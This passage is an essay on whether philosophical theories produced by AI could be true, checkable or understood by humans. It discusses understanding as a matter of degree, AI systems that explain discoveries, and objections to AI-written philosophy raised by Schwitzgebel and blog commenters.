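A theory of knowledge that no human understands could still be true. It might even explain knowledge, if explaining knowledge means correctly saying what knowing consists in. But at present we would rarely have good reason to call a philosophical theory like this a success. Physicists can check an AI's detector design with software that doesn't depend on that AI, whereas we could check the theory only against our own verdicts. Agreement with those might just mean that the theory reproduces our mistakes, which are easier to find in a theory we can follow.

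Few theories are likely to stay completely baffling. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) treat understanding as a practical achievement that comes in degrees and that people must be able to communicate. Different people might understand different parts of a theory, or use it successfully before they can say why it works. Machines could also help people understand theories. Krenn's group needed weeks to understand a quantum experiment that a computer had designed in 2017, but later wrote a program that presents its solutions as simplified diagrams, which physicists can usually understand immediately. Krenn and Champion now want AI teachers that explain a discovery, answer questions and set exercises.

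Some philosophers would object even if the teaching worked. Eric Schwitzgebel opposes papers that an AI has written and a human has merely "nodded through". One of his premises is that human experts think differently from language models, and better. A commenter in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) disputes this premise, and it could become false as models improve. Another objection doesn't depend on how good the models are. A commenter at Leiter Reports suggests that philosophers may gain something valuable by working to understand things for themselves, and that this could outweigh any gain in efficiency.

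This is a good reason not to let a machine do all our thinking, but it doesn't count against the machine's theories. People can still do the work of understanding a theory that someone else produced. Students learn the liar paradox from others, for example, but each still has to work out why it is so hard to escape.
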